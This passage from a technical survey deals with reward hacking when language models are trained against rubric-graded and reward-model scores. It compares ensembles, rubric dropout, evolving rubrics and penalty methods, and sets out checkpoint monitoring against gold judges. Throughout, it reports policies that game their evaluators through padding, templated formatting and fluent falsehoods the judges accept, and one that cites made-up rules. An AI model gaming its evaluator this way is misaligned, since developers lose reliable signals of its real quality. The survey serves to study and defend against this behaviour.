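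Averaging ten models delayed the decline further than averaging six but didn't raise the peak. The researchers suspect the peak didn't rise because the four extra models were less accurate. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, a policy trained with a WARM model averaged from five reward models had a win rate of 60.7% after one pass through the data, compared with 0.1% for an unshaped score. The policy got worse during the second pass.

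### When every model makes the same mistake

The earlier split of a judge's score into quality, bias and noise shows what a combination can and cannot remove. If $k$ reward models share the bias $B$ and each adds its own noise $\epsilon_i$, their mean is

$$r_{\text{true}} + B + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \epsilon_i$$

Averaging the scores of five models with independent noise reduces the variance of the noise to a fifth. If the noise of any two models has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three fifths, and no number of models can reduce it below half. Averaging does not reduce the shared bias $B$. Taking the lowest score does not remove it either, because the bias raises every score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that suits the biased average.

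Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for shared errors in reward models trained on human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within a size, and trained five reward models from each one for every task. The 25 reward models for a given size and task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

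Ensembles of separately pretrained models were therefore more useful than ensembles that shared a pretrained model. On summaries, with the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, the win rate against the starting policy was 90% for separately pretrained ensembles, 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretrained model, and 85.3% for a single reward model. Pretraining several models is too expensive for most developers, and WARM can't combine separately pretrained models.

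Even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent several exploits. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data. Far from that data, they can all extrapolate the same pattern incorrectly, and their agreement then makes the wrong scores look reliable.

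More recent tests had similar results. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other methods for making reward models more robust, using preference data in which biased responses tended to be of higher quality. The other two methods were InfoRM, which filters out information irrelevant to the preference, and RRM, which adds artificial examples to the training data. The policy became more biased with all three methods because all three reward models scored biased responses above unbiased ones. Panels of judges have the same weakness. The unanimous panel in Zhou's experiments, a form of the lowest-score rule, still accepted 55% of wrong answers.

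### Dropping part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* varies the score by changing which criteria count at each step. It adds a switch $m_j$ for each criterion to the ordinary rubric reward:

$$r_m = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

As before, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is the judge's verdict on it. The switch is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not, and the mask is the full set of switches. At each step, the method draws a new mask that drops a fraction $f$ of the criteria but always keeps at least three. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

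All responses to a prompt share one mask. If each response had its own, one reply about the feverish baby might be scored on emergency advice and another on asking the baby's age, so the difference between their scores would partly reflect the random choice of mask. Sharing the mask also gives the whole group the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO calculates the advantages.

The paper offers a variance argument for why this should help. Let $d_{ij}$ be response $i$'s verdict on criterion $j$ minus the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's lead over its group is $u_i = \sum_j m_j w_j d_{ij}$. If each criterion drops out independently, then over many masks

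$$E[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_j w_j d_{ij} \qquad \text{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2 d_{ij}^2$$

Suppose half of the replies in a group meet each criterion, so a reply that meets one leads the group average by 0.5 on it. A broadly better reply leads on four criteria of weight 1, while another leads on a single criterion of weight 4. Both lead by 2 with the full rubric and by an average of 1 with $f = 0.5$, but the standard deviation of the lead is then 0.5 for the broadly better reply and 1 for the other. Dropout thus slows learning from a reply that relies on one criterion by making its reward noisier.

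Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the effect stronger in a simple case where each criterion is independently dropped half the time. If the replies in a group differ on only one criterion, there is no signal when that criterion is dropped. If half of the replies meet four criteria and the other half meet none, GRPO restores the advantages to full size whenever at least one of the four remains, which happens 94% of the time. The average push towards the better replies is therefore almost twice as strong when they are better on all four criteria as when they are better on only one.

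Dropout does not distinguish exploits from essential facts. If a single criterion covers advice on when to seek emergency care, dropout also slows the policy's learning of that advice. *Rubric Dropout* presents the variance argument as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

### What dropout changed in training

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics of almost 30 criteria on average, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on other prompts with their own rubrics, using both the training judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token. In the table, late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the last column gives the late share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected:

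| Test set and reward | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| HealthBench-Hard, 30% dropout | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| HealthBench-Hard, 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| ResearchQA, 30% dropout | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| ResearchQA, 50% dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

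Dropping about half of the criteria added 2.0 points to the late score on HealthBench-Hard and 7.0 on ResearchQA, with little effect on the peaks. Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and on ResearchQA the policy fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric run near its peak at step 200 would have given 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. A developer with a reliable gold judge would therefore gain more from stopping on time, and dropout mainly helps a developer who stops too late. The dropout run stayed ahead of the full-rubric run over two full passes through the data.

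The outputs support the explanation that dropout discourages templates. Late in the ordinary science run, every response reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. Training with dropout produced more varied text and kept more of the substance. For example, by step 600, responses from the ordinary medical run met 31.3% of the criteria that tested attention to the patient's context, while responses from the run with 50% dropout met 44.0%.

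Almost every setting had a single training run. The one exception was a 4-billion-parameter policy trained twice on medical prompts with 50% dropout, which had late gold scores of 23.1% and 26.2%. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the 2.0-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard, though much smaller than the 7.0-point gain on ResearchQA. Results for smaller policies were mixed. With 1.7 billion parameters, 50% dropout made no difference on medical prompts, while 30% dropout added 1.7 points. Nobody has yet reported a test on models above 8 billion parameters.

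The best dropout rate was around 30% to 50%. At 60%, the late medical score fell half a point below the full rubric's, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer. Dropout also can't fix a flaw shared by every version of the rubric. Removing half of the criteria at random doesn't help if none of them penalises false claims, or if the judge accepts fluent falsehoods under all of them.

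### Dropping near-duplicates together

Many generated rubrics state the same requirement several times. For a question about a childhood elbow injury, one rubric in the medical data has four overlapping criteria about why the risk falls with age, including one that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". An exploit that satisfies one of these criteria may satisfy all of them, in which case dropout hardly affects it, just as it hardly affects a broadly better answer.

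Suppose three criteria are near-duplicates and $f = 0.5$. If each drops out independently, all three disappear with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. In the other 87.5% of steps, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the exploit. Block dropout treats the three as a unit, so they all disappear 50% of the time. If the method instead drops exactly 5 of 10 criteria, chosen individually, all three disappear only 8.3% of the time.

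Before training, the researchers used a program to compare the wording of the criteria and link those above a fixed similarity threshold into blocks. The program split any block that grew too large, so that a shared topic would not merge most of a rubric into one block. In saved responses to eight science prompts, the criteria overlapped so much that dropping half of them independently removed only about 20% of the variation in rewards within a group of responses. The researchers estimate that dropping them in blocks would remove about 30%.

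In the main comparison, block dropout had higher late gold scores than independent dropout in both fields and at all three model sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, depends on which runs are compared. Block dropout scored 25.9% against 23.1% in the later pair of runs, but 25.1% against 26.2% in the earlier pair. Because block dropout scored higher in all six settings of the main comparison, there is mild evidence that it works better, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

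### Weighting the most informative criteria

Tyagi and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite approach in 2026. Their method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria that some responses in a group meet and others don't, because these separate the responses best. According to the summary in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), POW3R scores each category of criteria separately and averages the results. Response $i$'s score in one category is

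$$\frac{\sum_j a_j w_j\, c_{ij}}{\sum_j a_j w_j}$$

where the sums cover the criteria in that category and $c_{ij}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ for response $i$. The multiplier $a_j$ depends on how much the verdicts vary within the group. If half of the responses meet a criterion, the standard deviation of its verdicts is 0.5. If one in eight does, it is 0.33, and if all do, it is zero. The method blends these values with an equal weighting and limits how far any multiplier can go.

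In the medical experiments in *Rubric Dropout*, POW3R did worse than training on the full, unmodified rubric. Its peak gold score was about the same (31.0%), but its late score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the full rubric, and the training judge wrongly accepted 42.2% of criteria, the highest share of any run. POW3R trailed the full-rubric run at every checkpoint the researchers compared. They suggest that when the policy is just learning to exploit a criterion, the verdicts on that criterion vary a lot because some responses contain the exploit and others don't. POW3R would then give the criterion extra weight just as the exploit starts to spread.

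The test was not entirely fair to POW3R. The rubrics had no categories for the method to balance, and the researchers recalculated the multipliers from each new group, while the original version smooths them over time. Smoothing might have reduced the extra weight on a newly discovered exploit. The deficit of 1.2 points is also smaller than the difference between the two repeated dropout runs, so another run of POW3R could well have matched the full rubric.

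## Updating the evaluator during training

Dropping criteria at random changes which parts of a rubric count, but it can't add missing criteria. A fixed evaluator also becomes less useful as training goes on. The policy begins to write responses unlike any the evaluator's designers had seen, with faults they never listed. It also learns to meet many of the listed criteria every time, so those criteria no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

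Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has ten criteria of equal weight, and every reply in a group now meets the same eight. Those eight add 0.8 to each score, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. It then divides by the standard deviation, so the advantage depends entirely on the other two criteria and any mistakes the judge makes on them. If the replies also tie on those two, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured such ties in a system that alternated between training the policy and training a rubric writer on a fixed schedule. All the replies had the same reward in 27% to 32% of groups up to step 800, and in 44% at step 1,000.

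The older remedy is iterated preference collection, in which developers ask people to compare responses from the latest policy, retrain the reward model on the new comparisons and continue training. Each round needs new human labels, so developers can run only a few. Newer methods use a language model to read the policy's recent responses and write new criteria or penalties, often at every training step.

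### New criteria from pairs of responses

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, keep a human-written rubric and add to it during training. For each prompt, their method, OnlineRubrics, takes four steps:

1. It samples eight responses from the current policy and eight from a control model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
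2. It shows each pair to OpenAI's o3-mini, along with the existing rubric. The model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge grades the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

In one of the paper's examples, a rubric rewards an answer for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Two answers say this, but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The fixed rubric gives both full marks, while comparing the answers reveals the difference. The second remark is wrong, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, yet the paper presents it as a strength. A criterion based on that remark would reward an error.

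Rezaei and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to add criteria. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the update that true quality would give the policy, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the update from the rubric. Then

$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \le \sqrt{E\,\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2}\;\sum_{j\ \text{omitted}} |w_j|$$

where $\nabla \log \pi$ measures how sensitive a response's probability is to the policy's parameters. Adding an omitted criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. The result gives no reason to add a criterion that isn't part of true quality, which can make the update worse.

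The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts for the first three results below, and on expert science and maths prompts for the last:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With fixed general criteria added | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
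| With criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of responses were more useful than criteria drawn from single responses. But correcting for length reduced the gain over the human-written rubric on AlpacaEval from about 8 points to about 3, and a fixed set of general criteria did nearly as well on the corrected measure. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the gain was about four questions.

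The choice of control may matter more for reward hacking than these benchmarks suggest. If the policy has gradually developed a habit, the previous step's responses probably share it, so comparing current responses with them won't reveal it. A comparison with the starting model's responses could, because those would still lack the habit.

### Evolving rubrics for research reports

Research reports are harder to grade because the judge may need facts that the rubric writer did not know. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Before training, they ran a search on each question and had GPT-4.1 write an initial rubric from the results. These criteria applied throughout training.

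At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the reports in a group, the searches behind them and the current rubric. It then writes positive criteria, which reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric lacks. It also writes negative criteria, which penalise bad habits such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. To keep the rubric short, the method deletes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same. It ranks the other added criteria by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the highest-ranked.

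Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but the evolving criteria account for little of that gain. A policy trained with only the first rubric scored at most 2 points lower on average, though the gap widened during training. Searching before writing the first rubric also helped: in a separate test of fixed rubrics, 500 steps of training raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7 with search and to 55.6 without it. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results.

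Keeping the criteria with the widest spread may have the same drawback that *Rubric Dropout* suggested for POW3R. A criterion that the policy is just learning to exploit has a wide spread, so it stays in the rubric. The deletion rule also removes added criteria that every report fails, even if they describe something the policy still has to learn.

### Replacing only the criteria that every response meets

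*RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) replaces only the criteria on which every response gets full marks, and keeps those that every response fails. When a prompt has at least one criterion to replace, GPT-5.4 compares the eight current responses and writes up to three replacements. Before the policy learns from these responses, the judge grades them again on the new criteria. Each replacement keeps the maximum score of the criterion it replaces, so the scale and the weight of the other criteria stay the same.

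The main test was writing video scripts. In one group, all eight scripts got full marks for including the elements the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script scored zero on it because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Replacements worked best when they targeted flaws. Over four training runs per setting, a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 75.8 out of 100 with flaw-based replacements, 74.0 with replacements that described desirable qualities, and 72.0 with a fixed rubric for each prompt. Penalising a flaw lets the policy fix it in different ways, which may suit creative work. An adaptation of DR Tulu's method scored 70.4, lower than the fixed rubric, but it lacked the search that the original method relies on.

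GPT-5.4 wrote the replacements and gave these scores, so it may have favoured its own criteria. In a blind test, however, human raters preferred the scripts from flaw-based training in 38 of 60 pairs and those from the fixed rubric in 13. The gains were small on two other benchmarks, one for writing and one for general text generation. On WritingBench, for example, the scores were 8.34 and 8.26 out of 10.

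### Training the rubric writer with the policy

The rubric writers in OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu and RARE are not trained during the run. Three other systems from 2026 train the writer along with the policy, using one model for both roles. The model writes several responses to a prompt in one role and several rubrics in the other. A fixed judge scores the responses against the rubrics. The policy earns reward for high scores, and the writer earns reward for rubrics that distinguish between the responses. As the policy improves, easy criteria no longer distinguish between its responses, so the writer has to find harder ones.

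Rewarding criteria only for how well they separate replies would be risky, because a criterion that requires headings can do this just as well as one about medical advice. The three systems differ mainly in how they guard against this risk.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, give the policy and the writer separate adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters added to a shared model. The writer's reward has four equal parts: the spread of scores, the variety of the criteria, similarity to a reference rubric, and usefulness for revision. To measure usefulness, the policy revises its answers using the new rubric, and the judge checks whether their scores on the reference rubric rise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts and also tested a version without the reference rubric:

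| Reward | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| After initial fine-tuning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference rubric | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without the reference rubric | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the reference rubric, the policy improved almost as much on HealthBench, whose easier prompts it had trained on, but did worse than the untrained model on the other two benchmarks. A policy can therefore improve on the training domain even when the writer has drifted towards narrow criteria. Each result comes from one run, and the same model judged both the training and the HealthBench answers. OnlineRubrics did badly in these experiments. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored 8.0 on HealthBench-Hard, although an 8-billion-parameter policy did about as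 well with it as with the fixed rubric.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to respond to prompts and to write new grading criteria. It always grades responses on a fixed base rubric as well as the new criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects new criteria that are false, redundant or unsupported by the prompt. The reward for writing a rubric is also higher when it ranks the responses similarly to the model's other rubrics for the same prompt. The system keeps up to ten added criteria per prompt for later training steps and drops those that every response satisfies.

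Over three runs, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with EvoRubric averaged 45.1 on HealthBench, compared with 38.9 for a fixed rubric and 42.3 when GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria. Annotators found that 5.1% of the final criteria were invalid with the frozen checker and 39.1% without it. Without the checker, the policy also scored below the untrained model on a Chinese medical benchmark. In a blind comparison on 50 medical prompts, people preferred EvoRubric's answers in 48% of cases and the GPT-4.1 version's in 38%. EvoRubric's answers tended to be more concise but less complete.

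The third system, RACE, comes from Chen and colleagues and trains the two roles at different times. It switches to the writer when too many groups have uniformly high scores, and back to the policy when the writer stops improving. The writer practises on pairs of varied responses that an earlier rubric barely separated. If $m$ is the lead that the new rubric gives the response the old rubric preferred, and $m_{\text{old}}$ is its old lead, the writer's reward is

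$$\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\;0.05)}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A lead of 0.01 that grows to 0.05 therefore earns the full reward. But the formula takes the old ranking as correct. If the old rubric preferred the worse response, the writer learns to widen the mistake, and if the two responses tied, an arbitrary rule picks the one to favour.

RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for a fixed schedule. The benchmarks have checkable answers in subjects such as maths, code and general knowledge, so the scores provide little evidence about reward hacking in open-ended work.

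### Penalties for habits that appear during training

Some qualities of a good story or counselling reply are hard to put into a rubric. Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore keeps a reward model as the main score and subtracts penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

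$r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows the habit that penalty $j$ describes and 0 otherwise. If a padded reply scores 1.6 and triggers two penalties, its reward is 0.6. A plainer reply that scores 1.2 and triggers none keeps its full score, so training favours it.

Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees their scores, whether each scored above its group's average, and the penalties already in force. It looks for faults in the above-average responses, since training reinforces those responses. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a second check rejects it if an existing penalty already covers the fault. At most one new penalty takes effect each time. A smaller judge then checks every response against all the penalties in force, and the method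 removes a penalty once no response in a step triggers it. The large model works in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

In the experiments, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was trained for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the benchmark rated simulated conversations from 1 to 6. The creative writing reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories, and the benchmark scored stories out of 100.

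| Task and reward | Peak | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With Dynalize, quality still fell slightly from its peak, but on both tasks the final score was higher than that of the best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone. Early stopping could not have produced a gain this large. GLM 5.2 also graded the benchmarks, which could have favoured a policy that avoids the faults it detects. When two other judges regraded the counselling conversations, the advantage late in training was at least as large. The paper reports no comparison by human raters.

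The habits that spread without penalties were easy to see across many outputs. About 60% of counselling replies came to open with the same casual word, and almost all the stories contained the same science-fiction word, whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In the story-writing run, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59% over the run.

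Dynalize found 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories, covering faults such as asking several questions at once, lecturing patients on psychology they hadn't asked about, and adding sentimental epilogues. At the end of training, counselling replies showed fewer than two of these faults on average, compared with more than four without penalties. Rare faults disappeared within a few steps, but the most common persisted at a low rate. On the counselling benchmark, natural, unformulaic communication improved most, from 2.52 to 3.66 late in training.

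Penalties were still needed in longer conversations. When the policy continued its own conversation with a simulated patient for up to four replies, quality again fell with the reward model alone and stayed high with Dynalize.

### Retraining the reward model instead

The Dynalize researchers also tried to correct the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the policy's responses. In each pair, the preferred response had a high score and no penalties, and the rejected response had at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original model.

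A policy trained on the new reward model still improved at first and then got worse as its reward rose. The penalties that Dynalize found in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones, so the policy was apparently exploiting different weaknesses. This is evidence against relying on a single correction, but it is not a full test of iterated preference collection, because the researchers retrained only once and the labels came from the penalties and the old reward model, not from people.

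### The costs of changing the evaluator

When the evaluator changes, scores from different steps are no longer comparable. An average that falls from 0.9 to 0.7 may mean that the policy got worse or that the criteria got harder. GRPO itself only needs every response in a group to face the same version of the evaluator, but developers need a constant measure to follow progress. Most of the designs keep part of the evaluator fixed:

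| Method | Who writes the new criteria | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | The human-written rubric |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | The first rubric, based on a search |
| RARE | GPT-5.4 | The score scale and all criteria not yet fully met |
| EvoRubrics | An adapter trained with the policy | The reference rubric in the writer's reward |
| EvoRubric | The policy's own model | The base rubric and the validity checker |
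| RACE | The policy's own model | The judge |
| Dynalize | GLM 5.2 | The reward model |

RARE's constant scale does not make scores comparable as the rubric changes, because 0.8 on a harder rubric represents a different level of quality. A fixed base rubric gives developers a score they can compare over time and prevents new criteria from displacing the original requirements. However, the policy also trains on the base rubric, so it can still raise that score by exploiting the rubric.

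Updates also come after a bad habit has begun to spread. Under Dynalize, the casual opening word spread just as it did without penalties until a penalty covered it. Some delay is likely with a sample of 32 responses. If a habit appears in 1% of responses, spread evenly over prompts, the sample has about a 4% chance of containing it under at least two different prompts. At 5% the chance is 47%, and at 20% it is 99%. If the penalty comes so late that every response in a group triggers it, it cancels out and gives the policy no training signal. Repairing a rubric before training avoids the delay for faults that developers can foresee. Methods that write new criteria at every step react sooner, but they need many more calls to the writer.

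A policy can learn to exploit the model that writes the rubrics. In OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu, RARE and EvoRubric, the rubric writer reads the policy's responses, so a response that presents a weakness as a strength could lead to a criterion that rewards the weakness. The writer in EvoRubrics sees only the prompt, so responses can't mislead it this way, but it shares a base model with the policy. Ding and colleagues warn that the two may amplify each other's biases. EvoRubric's frozen checker removes many bad criteria but shares the starting model's blind spots. Agreement among several rubrics protects less, because one model wrote them all and they may share a mistake.

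Penalties can also suppress harmless style. Several of Dynalize's counselling penalties target casual openings, frequent dashes or tentatively worded questions, all of which a good counsellor might use. The paper defends these penalties on the grounds that such habits are harmless in one reply but become a problem when they appear in most replies. Yet the judge evaluates each reply separately, so it penalises occasional use as heavily as constant use. GLM 5.2 is instructed to leave neutral style alone and is allowed to propose nothing. Removing penalties that no response triggers gives the policy back some freedom, but the habits can then return. In the story-writing run, a penalty for excessive length took effect at step 25, later lapsed, and had to be reintroduced at step 45.

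## Detecting reward hacking in a run and acting on it

To repair an evaluator during training, a person or a model has to notice that a bad habit has begun to spread. The training score does not help with this. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training score was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before, even in the two runs with the weak judge, where the panel's score had peaked around the middle of training. Developers therefore need measurements that training does not push upwards, taken often enough to act in time.

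### A routine for each checkpoint

The routine starts with a few hundred prompts held out of training. At regular intervals, the policy answers all of them, and the training judge and a gold judge from a different model family grade the answers with the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues did this every 25 steps with 300 prompts per field. At one call per answer, their panel of three models needs 900 calls per checkpoint, and a single gold judge would need 300.

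The warning sign is that the two scores move apart. The size of the gap at any one moment shows much less, because one judge may simply be stricter than the other. The table gives two invented runs:

| Step | Run A, training judge | Run A, gold judge | Run B, training judge | Run B, gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
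| 300 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

In run A, the gold judge's score stays 0.20 below the training judge's, and the policy improves by both measures. In run B, the two scores are nearly equal at the start, and at step 100 the gap between them is still less than half of run A's. The gold score then stops rising, and by step 300 it has fallen while the training score has kept rising.

If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.012, so a fall of 0.01 from one checkpoint to the next may just be noise. A gold score that stays flat or falls over three or four checkpoints while the training score rises is a better reason to pause the run.

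A policy can also fool the gold judge, as the Llama model that cited made-up rules did, so the routine needs measurements that involve no judge, the simplest of which is length. In the science runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew to 2.4 times their original length under the weak judge and 1.6 times under the strong one. Growth alone doesn't prove padding, since a fuller answer may be better, but growth that continues after the gold score has levelled off is suspicious.

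Repeated phrases are nearly as easy to track. A program can calculate the share of prompts whose answers contain each short sequence of words, then list the sequences whose share has risen most since training began. A phrase that appears in answers to hundreds of unrelated prompts is worth investigating. The same method works for headings, bullet points and other layout features. Tracking phrases would have caught the casual opening word that spread through the counselling replies in the Dynalize experiments but looked harmless in any single reply.

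Evaluators need to read answers as well as count suspicious habits in them. The highest-scoring answers are the most useful to read because training reinforces them, and comparing early ones with recent ones helps. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment with its planted biases, recommend first picking out a suspicious habit, then measuring how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, and then closely reading answers from the stretch where it rises. A convincing case shows that the habit was rare before that stretch, rose sharply during it, and kept earning high scores afterwards.

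Readers can judge consistently how strongly a response shows a habit once they know what to look for. Five of the CHERRL researchers independently labelled a planted habit as absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses, without knowing the training step or the score. All five agreed on 85 responses, and on 34 of the other 35 their labels differed by only one grade. A developer facing an unknown exploit has a harder task because they have no description of the habit.

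Counting and casual reading will miss answers that are fluent but wrong. To catch these, a developer can add some prompts with known answers to the held-out set, or have an expert check the facts in a few responses at each checkpoint.

### The exploitation rate

An average score combines what the policy could already do with what it has just learned. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure, the exploitation rate, that looks only at recent learning. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at this checkpoint but marked it as unmet at the previous one. The rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

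$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that every panel member rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40, and all three panel members reject criteria with a total weight of 26, the rate is 26/40, or 65%. This estimate is conservative because it excludes criteria that only two of the three reject.

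Using a stronger judge kept the rate of false credit from growing but did not eliminate it. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of the policy's newly gained credit that the panel judged false rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

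Using a larger policy did not prevent exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. These reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise even when the amount of false credit falls. Suppose newly credited criteria have a total weight of 100 early in a run, and the panel rejects 39 of that. Later, the policy has learned most of what it honestly can, so new credit has a weight of only 40, of which the panel rejects 26. The rate has risen from 39% to 65%, but the weight of false credit has dropped by a third. Developers should therefore plot the rejected weight alongside the rate. A shrinking total probably doesn't fully explain the rising rate in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, since they found that training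 produced more of the same errors as it went on.

The trend is also a better signal than a fixed threshold here, because the starting level depends on the field and the judge. The rate was 63% at the first science checkpoint, so a developer using a fixed threshold such as 50% would have stopped the science run at once and let the medical run continue for some time.

The exploitation rate cannot detect a flaw in the rubric, because the panel grades with the same criteria as the training judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the rate stayed low and steady, but the answers did badly when the panel judged them without the rubric. The checkpoint routine should therefore include an occasional comparison that the panel judges without the rubric.

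### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Grading by three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, and some developers have no access to such models. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no outside judge. It compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 prompts with the rubric added to its instructions and writes ten answers to each. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers in two situations, with the rubric in view and with only the prompt:

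$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell_{\text{prompt only}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability that the policy gives each token of the answer $y$. Suppose the average is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.5, so the rubric makes a typical token about 1.65 times as probable. If training brings the gap to −0.2, the factor falls to 1.22. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same answer whether or not it is given the rubric, which suggests that it has learned the rubric's criteria.

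In the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It kept moving towards zero until the last checkpoint with the strong judge, but levelled off or reversed partway through with the weak judge, presumably because the policy was learning to write things that the weak judge credited but the rubric didn't call for. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

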